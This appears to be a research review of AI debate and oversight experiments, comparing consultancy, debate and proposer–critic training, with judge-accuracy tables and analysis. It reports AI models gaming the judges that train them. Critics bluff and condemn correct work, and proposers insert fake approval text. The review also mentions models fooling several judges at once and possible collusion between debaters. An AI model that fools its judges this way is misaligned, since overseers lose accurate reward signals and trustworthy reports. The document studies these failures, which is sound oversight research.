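For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant by the same method and tested it in three ways. Single consultancy is the usual form. Ensembled consultancy runs single consultancy twice, once for each answer, and compares the judge's confidence in the two. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

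Ensembling helps when a judge is too trusting overall. Suppose the judge gives a consultant a score of 0.8 when the consultant is right and 0.6 when the consultant is wrong. In single consultancy, the judge accepts both and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the judge compares the two scores and picks the right answer because its score is higher.

The accuracies below are averaged over all checkpoints. To sort the questions by difficulty, Arnesen and colleagues asked the supervised debater which answer it would rather defend. They called a question easy if the debater chose the right answer, which it did 66% of the time.

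| Judge accuracy | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides, since debate is only two points ahead of double consultancy on average. But debate was the only one of the four methods in which judge accuracy clearly rose as the models became more skilled. Accuracy rose on both easy and hard questions, so the gain did not come only from questions that the debater could already answer.

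### Quoting, repetition and a second judge

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. The consultant quoted 70% less, though the amounts varied so much that this trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first, although its prompt asked for new material.

The consultant's success is a worse sign because the judge was told that the consultant might lie, that only verified quotations deserved trust, and that weak evidence was a sign the consultant was defending the wrong answer. The consultant still became more convincing while supplying less quoted evidence. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent discourages this, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one. But an opponent alone doesn't guarantee that debaters learn to quote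 more. The debaters in the 2023 experiment could also quote as much as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

To check whether the models had learned the quirks of one judge, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, without any special training, judge the same checkpoints. The checkpoints' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to persuade the judge they trained against in ways that worked less reliably on other judges.

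Both judges behind the 0.98 correlation are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. The correlation also compares persuasiveness, so a trick that fooled both judges would raise it just as a better argument would. Later work shows that such tricks exist. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models by self-play against judges that had no answer key. By the end, the judges approved 91% of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers, while its accuracy stayed at about 30%. The pattern was similar for models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When three judges had to approve an answer unanimously, 55% of the wrong answers still passed, compared with 57% for the strictest judge alone. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, 47% would have passed. Adding judges gave little protection because the same wrong answers tended to fool all of them.

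### What happened to the dishonest side

The dishonest side's win rate against a copy of itself fell by about 4 points during the last run, matching the rise in judge accuracy. The model's dishonest arguments very probably improved too, because the training pairs came from both sides of every question, so it practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones.

In the published figures, the first and last models won 31% and 67% of their matches against an average checkpoint, which puts them about 262 Elo points apart. If judge accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which are plausible values, the honest side's lead over the dishonest side grew from about 191 to 230 points. By this rough estimate, the honest side gained only 39 points more than the dishonest side, so most of the model's improvement would have helped both sides equally.

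This probably overstates the dishonest side's gain, because the two ratings are not on quite the same scale. A model won a tournament match if its average confidence over two debates was even slightly higher than its opponent's. An honest debater that improved slightly on nearly every question could win most matches, even if the dishonest debater had learned nothing. Only matches between the new dishonest debater and the old honest one could rule this out. Radhakrishnan did rate the honest and dishonest sides separately, and Bowman concluded from that project that the dishonest debater had become more effective.

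The evidence from consultancy is clearer because no opponent improves at the same time. The judge accepted the supervised consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's about half the time (Arnesen and colleagues give both 50% and 52%). Suppose judge accuracy was 68%, its average, at both points. Before training, the judge would then have accepted 54% of the consultants arguing for the right answer and 18% of those arguing for the wrong one. Afterwards, it would have accepted 68% and 32%, so the success rate of consultants arguing for the wrong answer would have almost doubled with no change in accuracy. Training made the model more persuasive in both settings, but in debate the honest side gained more than the dishonest side.

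The dishonest side also won much more often where the honest side had less to support its case. It won about 34% of debates on hard questions, where the supervised model would have preferred to defend the wrong answer, and 18% on easy ones.

### Why rebuttals hardly mattered

Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of the mutual refutation that Irving and colleagues had hoped would make debate work. Their debaters sometimes appeared to refute each other, but judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with double consultancy, in which neither side could reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models for single-turn debates, and judges were as accurate on these as on two-turn debates.

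The single-turn experiment also isolates the effect of training with an opponent. With only one speech each, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so the models differ only in which one they trained for. At the start, the judge was equally accurate on both. From about halfway through training, it was more accurate on every debate checkpoint than on any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. So the opponent seems to have helped mainly by changing what the model learned to say in its opening speech, perhaps because baseless claims earn less reward when the judge can compare them with evidence for the other answer.

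Rebuttals also added little in later tests on other tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics responded to solutions to coding problems and logic puzzles. For the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. However, those debaters were not trained to debate, and rebuttals might still provide a useful training signal.

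Whether stronger debaters would help the judge more depends on why the rebuttals failed. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that either their debaters were not refuting each other in any meaningful way or the judge gained nothing from reading the refutations. If an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at rebuttal, a more capable model could do better, giving the honest side an advantage that these experiments didn't measure. If the judge can't use rebuttals, stronger debaters would help only if the better evidence for the right answer is visible in the speeches themselves. That is a reasonable hope for questions about a story, where the text supports one answer and a program can check the quotations, but less so for a long technical argument.

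The second case is more worrying because a stronger liar may not need a claim that is obviously unsupported. Earlier debate research had identified obfuscated arguments, which are long, complicated chains of reasoning for a wrong answer that the honest debater cannot refute simply. The honest debater then needs a rebuttal that the judge can follow, and neither self-play project showed that its judge could use one. In the reinforcement-learning runs that Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026, an extra rebuttal turn helped, but only after they deliberately weakened the judge.

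## What did longer reinforcement-learning runs in 2026 do to dishonest critics?

In the self-play experiments on short stories, one debater had to defend a wrong answer on every question. The reinforcement-learning experiments of 2026 dropped this rule and used proposer–critic debate on mathematics problems, with a frozen judge. Neither side had to lie, but the critic's reward encouraged false criticism of correct work.

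The critic exists only to improve the proposer. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's solutions are correct. The proposer can therefore keep improving while the critic becomes thoroughly dishonest and the judge gets much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

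### Measuring a judge that can fail in two directions

The correlation that Kenton and colleagues track in place of judge accuracy is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It compares the judge's verdicts with the truth using four counts. *TP* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the number of right solutions it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *TN* the number of wrong solutions it rejects. Then

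MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

A judge scores 1 if its verdicts are always right, 0 if they are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if they are always wrong. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this score during training.

The table gives three invented judges, each with 100 solutions to assess.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
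|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78% | 0.44 |
| After the proposer learns to fool the judge | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82% | 0.29 |
| After the critic learns to fool the judge | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 43% | 0.23 |

The first judge's MCC is (63 × 15 − 15 × 7) / √(78 × 70 × 30 × 22), or 840 / 1,898. The second judge is more accurate, but it accepts 80% of wrong solutions instead of 50%, and its MCC is lower.

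A proposer could still learn from the third judge, which accepts only 30% of right solutions but also only 5% of wrong ones. A right solution therefore earns 25 points more on average than a wrong one, compared with 17.5 points more under the second judge. The proposer learns from this difference, and a critic that lowers the reward for all solutions equally does not remove it.

MCC also depends somewhat on the share of right solutions. A judge that always accepted 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones would score 0.45 if the proposer were right 66% of the time and 0.43 if it were right 75% of the time. Proposer accuracy in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues was roughly in that range. At 95% accuracy, the same judge would score only 0.27, so a large fall in MCC on a task the proposer has nearly mastered may not mean that anyone has learned to fool the judge.

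### A critic that condemned every solution

Researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, to play both proposer and critic in a project that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own. The questions were the harder ones in MATH, a public collection of competition problems. In separate runs, the researchers used two frozen judges, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and the untrained Qwen model.

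With each judge, they compared four kinds of training. The first rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, and they expected it to give the best results. The second was consultancy, in which only the proposer addressed the judge, and they expected it to give the worst. The other two were debates. In the short form, the critic responded once. In the long form, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic had the last word.

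Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in all the runs. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate ended up between consultancy and training on true answers, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the four methods had similar accuracy throughout training. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly before training, so even a proposer without a critic received a reliable reward.

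In the long debate, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after about the first 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the long debate, it sometimes endorsed the solution at first and turned against it only in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

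The researchers blamed the game's rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection, never rewarded it for honesty, and let it speak last. They suggested penalising a critic when the proposer could show that a criticism was spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They had not tried either change, and thought each might expose a subtler failure.

The training algorithm probably helped the proposer keep improving. For each question it ran eight debates and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. If the critic's attacks lower all eight rewards by the same amount, the differences from the average stay the same, so the proposer can still learn which of its solutions survive best, as with the third judge in the table. This no longer works if the judge comes to reject everything, because then all eight rewards are equal.

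The evidence for the proposer's gain is thin. The curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers acknowledge that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than for consultancy. They also didn't run a critic whose weights stayed fixed, so it's unclear whether the advantage over consultancy came from training the critic or from having one at all.

### Debate against a judge-only baseline

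Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in August 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They used half the problems for training and half for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The untrained proposer did slightly worse, but overtook the judge after a little training.

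The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the players split the reward in proportion to the votes. Both players could reason in private before writing the text the judge saw.

To train both roles at once, the algorithm picked one turn of the debate at random and generated the earlier turns once. It then sampled several versions of the chosen turn and continued the debate from each one to the end. Only the chosen turn counted for training, so adding a rebuttal turn would cut the share of the batch that trains solution writing from about a half to about a third.

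Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the proposer faced the same judge without a critic. They also trained a proposer on the true answers to estimate the best possible result. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure progress.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

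Before rounding, training on true answers beat the baseline by 4.67 points and debate beat it by 2.11, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. This percentage is less certain than the accuracies because the ceiling, which is the accuracy from training on true answers, comes from one run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. If the true ceiling were equally far above the estimate, the share would be about 34%.

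The results after the peak matter more. Under the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward rose and the proposer's accuracy declined. With debate, MCC stayed steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Only someone with an answer key could have got the baseline's 72.6%, by stopping training at the right moment. Tasks that really need a judge have no answer key, so a developer who trained for too long would get a worse model without knowing it.

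Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the learning rate was lower and a smaller share of each batch went to solutions. Its accuracy also stopped improving before it reached the ceiling, and Kenton and colleagues cannot explain why.

### How much the pooled runs can support

The three baseline runs differ only in their random seeds. Of the four debate runs, three limited the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words, and one used a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled the debate runs after checking that they behaved alike and varied about as much as the baseline seeds did. So the result doesn't depend on one word limit, but each debate setting was run only once.

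To compare the peaks, the researchers found the best short stretch of validation results in each run, pooled these stretches by method, and estimated each method's accuracy from the pooled counts. In 100,000 random draws from these estimates, debate beat the baseline 99.87% of the time. They warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats attempts at the same problem as independent, when they tend to succeed or fail together. The calculation also treats all of a method's samples as coming from one model, so it ignores how much a fifth or sixth run might differ.

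Choosing each method's best stretch and then measuring accuracy on that same stretch inflates every score somewhat through luck. Debate's score may be inflated slightly more, because debate stays near its peak for longer and so has more chances of a lucky stretch. This bias doesn't affect the difference in the shape of the curves, which is the stronger result.

### What the proposer did when nobody objected

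Without a critic, the proposer learned to write text that imitated the judge or an opponent approving its solution. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The proposer also adopted a confident tone, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial.

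In one transcript from late in training, the problem involves nine letters that arrive on a secretary's pile in numerical order. The secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes next.

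The mistake concerns letter 9, which may already have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* earlier letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and summing over all possible piles gives 704. The judge followed the proposer's steps one by one, agreed with each, and accepted 128. It did not check whether the solution had left anything out, and a critic could have pointed out the omission.

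In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, and the results suggest why such habits spread so easily. The model trained on true answers did badly on new problems, but the proposer's success at persuading the judge carried over much better. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas a mathematical method helps only with certain ones. Best-of-*n* selection cannot show this kind of spread.

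### From conceding to bluffing

In the debates, the critic often conceded early in training and rarely did so by the end. This was true even when the prompt called the critic an honest broker, told it to confirm a correct solution, and described misleading the judge as a failure in its role. A second prompt asked only for the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics behaved the same way under both prompts because the reward was the same.

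The trained critic relied mainly on two kinds of argument. It pointed to steps that the proposer really had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and it quibbled about the wording of the problem, which won a few votes but seldom a majority. The first kind shows how hard it is to define dishonesty here. The judge decides only whether the final answer is right, so a critic can lead the judge to reject a correct answer by truthfully saying that a step is missing.

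When the solution was wrong, the critic could be very useful. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of a product and gave about 15.86. The critic correctly explained that the proposer's case could not occur, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution. The true minimum is about 15.97. The judge tried to find the minimum itself, got lost in the algebra, and rejected the solution because of the critic's point.

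In another problem, the proposer correctly found both values of a variable that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic called the solution wrong and accused the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the derivation and dismissed the objection. Its prompt had warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, and in the main experiment the judge continued to check the mathematics carefully.

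Two further runs used the true answers and a proposer with fixed weights to test whether the critic could do better. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge seldom changed its first opinion. Either problem would limit what an honest critic can achieve, while a dishonest one needs only to find a weakness it can exploit.

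### Matches between older and newer players

A level win rate in self-play doesn't show whether both sides are improving or neither is, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play. They matched proposers from different points in training with critics from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later.

Against a fixed critic, later proposers won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed proposer, later critics won more often for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the two returning to old tactics in a cycle. The proposer's accuracy levelled off around the same time.

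The earlier self-play projects lacked cross-play matches like these, but the matches have two limits. They pair only models from nearby points in training, so they don't show how the final critic would do against a proposer from the start. They also count the proposer's wins without separating right solutions from wrong ones, so a critic that wins more often may have become better at finding errors or better at inventing them. The critic went from conceding to objecting during training, but the matches don't show how much of its improvement came from that change.

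### What word limits prevented

The debate runs worked only because Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training with current models will by default produce a critic that hacks the judge, unless the rules restrain the players.

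This is the extreme case of the third judge in the table. When the judge rejects almost everything, a correct solution earns hardly more reward than a wrong one, so the proposer has nothing left to learn from.

The remedy was to limit the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held. Kenton and colleagues report results at 150 words and with no limit, but nothing in between, so the length at which the critic takes over is unknown.

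A short critique can point out a wrong multiplication, but it may be too short to explain a subtle error in a long argument. A word limit that keeps a dishonest critic from overwhelming the judge therefore also restricts an honest one, which Kenton and colleagues consider a serious drawback. Whatever the word limit, the critic also has an advantage because it reads the solution before writing and can adapt to it, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any criticism that follows.

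Several simpler measures did worse than debate. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than in the baseline. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws and debates against a ready-made critic with fixed weights did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. This is in some tension with the best-of-*n* result, where a stronger critic brought no detectable gain, though even the ordinary critic in that experiment had 50 attempts at each solution.

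### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To see whether the judge's own ability mattered, Kenton and colleagues removed its private reasoning and limited its explanations to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems unaided and had to rely on the debate.

The baseline quickly hacked the weakened judge. With a single critique, the MCC held up longer and the proposer was more accurate, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly as high a proposer accuracy as the normal judge had with a critique alone. Its MCC was lower from the start but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the MCC's rate of decline may matter more than its level, although a lower level does slow learning. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

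The critic behaved much worse in front of the weakened judge. It relied mostly on bluffs, such as attributing statements to the proposer that the proposer had never made, and the judge was easily swayed. Its valid objections were mostly about copying errors by the proposer. When the proposer had a rebuttal, the proposer also became more emphatic and accusatory, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

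One transcript from these runs gives an example of the extra turn's effect. The proposer solved a pair of equations correctly, and the critic urged the judge to look hard at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it had used it for. The judge ruled for the proposer in four sentences.

The rebuttal made the proposer more accurate but did not make the critic any more honest. Kenton and colleagues say they would have hoped for both players to behave better in the later turns.

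### Prompts to deceive that training overrode

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to deceive. Their prompt closely resembles the one Kirchner and colleagues used to instruct their sneaky prover to hide a flaw that changes the answer.

At first the proposer obeyed, and its accuracy was very low. Some early solutions were clumsy, and one gave 1,024 as the answer after its own calculation had found no solution. The judge was right to reject that answer, but its reasoning was evidently poor, since it had repeatedly miscalculated a root and at one point stated that 1,024 was the known correct answer.

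As training continued, the proposer stopped following the prompt and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of an ordinary proposer trained the same way, and debate again kept the judge reliable for longer than the baseline did. The baseline proposer took about 20% of the run to learn to ignore the prompt.

The sneaky prover differed because it was rewarded for doing what its prompt said. The 2026 runs rewarded only approval, and a correct solution is usually the easiest to get approved, so the instruction to lie stopped having an effect.

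In some runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. The reward encourages the attacks but discourages the defenses, because a critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge performed worse than it did with an ordinary critic, although the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

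Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a deceptive tendency learned in training. Debate training also assumes that both players are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues note that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge, and they don't claim that debate would correct such a model.

### Why two similar experiments looked so different

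The Qwen and Gemini experiments had almost the same rules, but the Qwen experiment is remembered for a judge that collapsed and the Gemini experiment for one that held up.

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder MATH questions, which the debaters had nearly mastered | Competition problems, with the proposer starting slightly below 66% |
| Frozen judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the untrained debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
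| Length of critique | Up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Measure of the judge | Share of verdicts that match the truth | MCC |
| Random seeds or runs | One seed | Three baseline runs, four debate runs |

Kenton and colleagues stress that the problems were different. The Qwen debaters had little left to learn, which they think is why the researchers held the debaters back by limiting the length of their reasoning. A nearly mastered task also encourages false criticism. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5% of debates, compared with 30% if the proposer is right 70% of the time. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's possible reward depends on the judge's mistakes.

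*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found in coding and logic tasks that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The Qwen judge was nearly perfect at the start, so its critic could add almost nothing useful. That explains why debate brought the Qwen judge no clear gain, but not why the Llama judge became so much worse.

The word limit probably explains more. A critique of 768 tokens is several times as long as one of 150 words, and when Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic also came to dominate, on problems that were far from mastered. In both experiments, then, a critic allowed to write at length learned to win by fooling the judge, but the proposer's accuracy rose in one and collapsed in the other. The Qwen critic may never have quite eliminated the difference between the rewards for right and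 wrong solutions, or the run may have ended too soon. Kenton and colleagues report progress as a percentage of a run, so the lengths are difficult to compare.

The choice of measure also exaggerates the contrast. In the invented table, a critic that fools the judge lowers judge accuracy by 35 points, but it lowers MCC by about 0.2, only a little more than a proposer that fools the judge does. False rejections lower judge accuracy especially sharply when most solutions are correct, as they were in the Qwen experiment. No experiment has yet varied the problems, the judge and the word limit one at a time, so how much of the difference each explains remains a matter of judgement.

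### Prover–estimator debate

Neither experiment tested obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with them. A prover, which may be honest or dishonest, breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken and breaks that one down, repeating the process until it reaches a claim simple enough to check directly. This is meant to stop a dishonest prover from gaining by hiding an error in one obscure subclaim, provided the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

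Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, to play this game on questions about long reading passages. More capable models checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote. This gave the estimator labels to learn from, which a frozen judge without an answer key does not provide.

The estimator trained to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training without lasting improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate after training, its estimates stayed close to 0.5, although it had access to the passage.

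During training, the prover's outputs hardly diverged from the original model's, and its average reward was mostly negative or near zero. In the sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Larger models did not help noticeably, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between what the game rewards at equilibrium and what gradual training can learn, and say the failure is structural, not merely a matter of scale. Their experiments were too limited to establish that. They updated the prover only about 20 times in 100 iterations, used shallow debates and small models, and had checkers that gave noisy verdicts. They list most of these limitations themselves and say the results do not refute the theory.

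The adversary in this experiment probably never started learning to be dishonest. Guan and Hou did not measure whether the prover hid errors in obscure claims, and a prover that stays close to its original weights has not learned to do so.

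## Does the result depend on who the judge is and whether it is retrained?

Kirchner's group retrained the verifier before every round, while the debate-training runs of 2024 and 2026 kept the judge's weights fixed, so their results are hard to compare. Kirchner's rising step counts come from a verifier trained on each new batch of deceptions, whereas a judge with fixed weights can't learn from its mistakes.

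### What each choice assumes about labels

Retraining a verifier requires problems with known answers (labels). Kirchner's group used labels both to train the verifier and to reward the provers, and Hammond and Adam-Day also assume that the verifier has labelled examples to learn from. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who had labels would use them directly instead of relying on a judge.

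There are still two reasons to retrain a checker. The developer may want solutions that are easy to check as well as correct, which was Kirchner's aim. Or the developer may have labels for some problems and hope that the checker's skill carries over to the rest. The skill will carry over only if deceptions on the unlabelled problems resemble those the checker has already seen.

A frozen judge needs no labels during training, so it suits the tasks Kenton and colleagues have in mind, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research, and questions that involve weighing values against each other. A developer would probably use the previous generation of a model to judge the next. But the judge's weaknesses stay the same while the debaters search for them, and the scheme depends on an opponent exposing the resulting errors. Kenton and colleagues mention updating the reward model during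 training as an alternative, but this would require new labels from a source that the model can't fool, and these become harder to get as the model improves. They expect debate to keep working better as models improve, because the model in training also helps the judge.

Retraining a checker also requires labels. If developers keep training a model against Kirchner's last verifier on unlabelled problems, that verifier stays fixed, like Kenton's judge, and can't learn from new tricks.

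### Training the verifier and the provers together

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained both sides of their code-checking games, using GPT-4o for the provers and the smaller GPT-4o mini for the verifier. For each programming problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o mini insert a subtle bug into one. The median bug changed seven characters, and each buggy program failed at least one test.

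In every game tested, the trained verifier was more accurate on new programs than a verifier trained alone. The gains were modest, about 11% for the best two games, in which the verifier could question one or two provers. In a simpler test, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of points had the same structure. This setup allowed exact control over how much the verifier could work out alone. In this test, a trained prover helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to solve it with help.

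Part of the gain in the code-checking games seems to come from how the verifiers learned from the labels. To correct verifiers that rejected too much, some verdicts were replaced with the true answers. This also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate on average, while average accuracy in the games changed little, so the games' advantage in average accuracy must have shrunk considerably. With this change, debate did particularly well at avoiding programs on which the verifier always failed. Because the provers trained too, these results don't show how the verifier would have done against a fixed deceiver.

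### A game with four visible squares

A 2026 experiment compared frozen and retrained judges in a version of Irving's pixel game. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four of them. The images were handwritten digits, items of clothing and photographs of objects. The researchers also made an altered version of each set, removing the simplest statistical differences between classes so that a basic classifier could only guess.

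In consultancy, one agent names a class, such as "7", and chooses the four squares that best support it. In debate, the first agent names a class, then the two agents take turns choosing squares until the judge has seen four. In the frozen-judge tests, the second agent didn't have to name a class and only tried to lower the judge's confidence in the first agent's claim. The agents were search programs that calculated their best moves against the judge, so they weren't trained.

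The researchers adjusted the agents' strength with a quantilizer, which ranks the available options and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. When *q* is 1, the choice is completely random, and as *q* shrinks, the agent gets closer to always taking the best option. Each option is at most 1/*q* times as likely as under random choice, so picking from the top 1% makes an option at most 100 times as likely, the same limit as best-of-100 selection.

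An invented example shows why this matters. The image is a 7, and there are five possible sets of squares. For each set, the table gives the judge's confidence in two classes.

| Squares shown | "7" | "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Set B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Set C | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Set D | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Set E | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A consultant at full strength names "1" and shows set A, because 0.90 is the highest score in the table. A consultant that picks at random from the best two sets for each class would average 0.65 for "7" and 0.60 for "1", so it names "7". The consultant gains from a false claim only if it can reliably show set A, which is a blind spot in the judge.

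### What pressure did to frozen and trained judges

The researchers trained the frozen judge on randomly chosen squares. The table shows how often the first agent named the right class, which corresponds to proposer accuracy. "No pressure" means the squares are chosen at random, so the agent names the class the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets.

| Images | No pressure | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
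|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

On all six sets of images, stronger consultants made true claims less often. Under debate, accuracy stayed close to the no-pressure level. Debate did best when both agents were equally strong, but even then it exceeded that level by less than three points, although a classifier that could see the whole image classified 97% of the altered clothing images correctly. The opponent seems to have mostly prevented the first agent from reaching sets like A, without giving the judge much new information.

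This was enough to help here because random squares usually favoured the true class. In many tasks, random evidence would be nearly useless. For instance, random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

A stronger opponent made the first agent's claims true slightly more often on nearly every set, but it made the judge less accurate, because some of the squares were chosen to confuse the judge. Kenton's results in mathematics also showed that the model being trained can stay accurate while its judge gets worse.

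The researchers then retrained the judge during the game. At each step, the agents played their best moves against the current judge, and the researchers updated the judge towards the true class. When this judge could see the first agent's claim, two-turn debate was no better than consultancy. On the digits, the agent was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and between 93.3% and 94.1% in debate, depending on the scoring rule. The judge had learned mostly to believe the claim. This worked because training had penalized the judge for believing false claims, so the agents gained little by making them.

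More pressure also affected trained judges differently from the frozen judge. In a separate set of runs on the altered clothing, accuracy in consultancy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when the agent searched 1,296 sets of squares instead of 324. But 1,296 sets are 2.2% of the possible ones, while the frozen judge faced a search of all of them. Each trained judge was also tested against an agent with the same search budget as the one it had trained against. These runs therefore don't show that a trained judge would withstand an agent much stronger than those it had trained against.

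Retraining can also fail completely. In another version, the judge learned only to predict whether the first agent's claim was right. In 10 of 13 runs, the agent's accuracy ended at about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, even though the judge's training error fell steadily. A judge can easily become accurate by rejecting claims that are nearly always false, but its verdicts then give the agent no incentive to tell the truth. Kirchner's group avoided this risk by making half of the verifier's training solutions correct.

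### Judges that stop checking

The judge's ability matters even without training. In the debate experiments in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed constant. The paper presents this as encouraging because a capable specialist judge might resist very persuasive debaters. But it assumes that both debaters really argue against each other, and the debaters weren't trained to exploit the judge.

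A capable judge also has to check what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two model pairings where debate didn't help, the judge checked solutions much less often once it had a critique to read. A dishonest critic would benefit from such a judge even if the judge could have found the answer alone.

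### People who changed their minds

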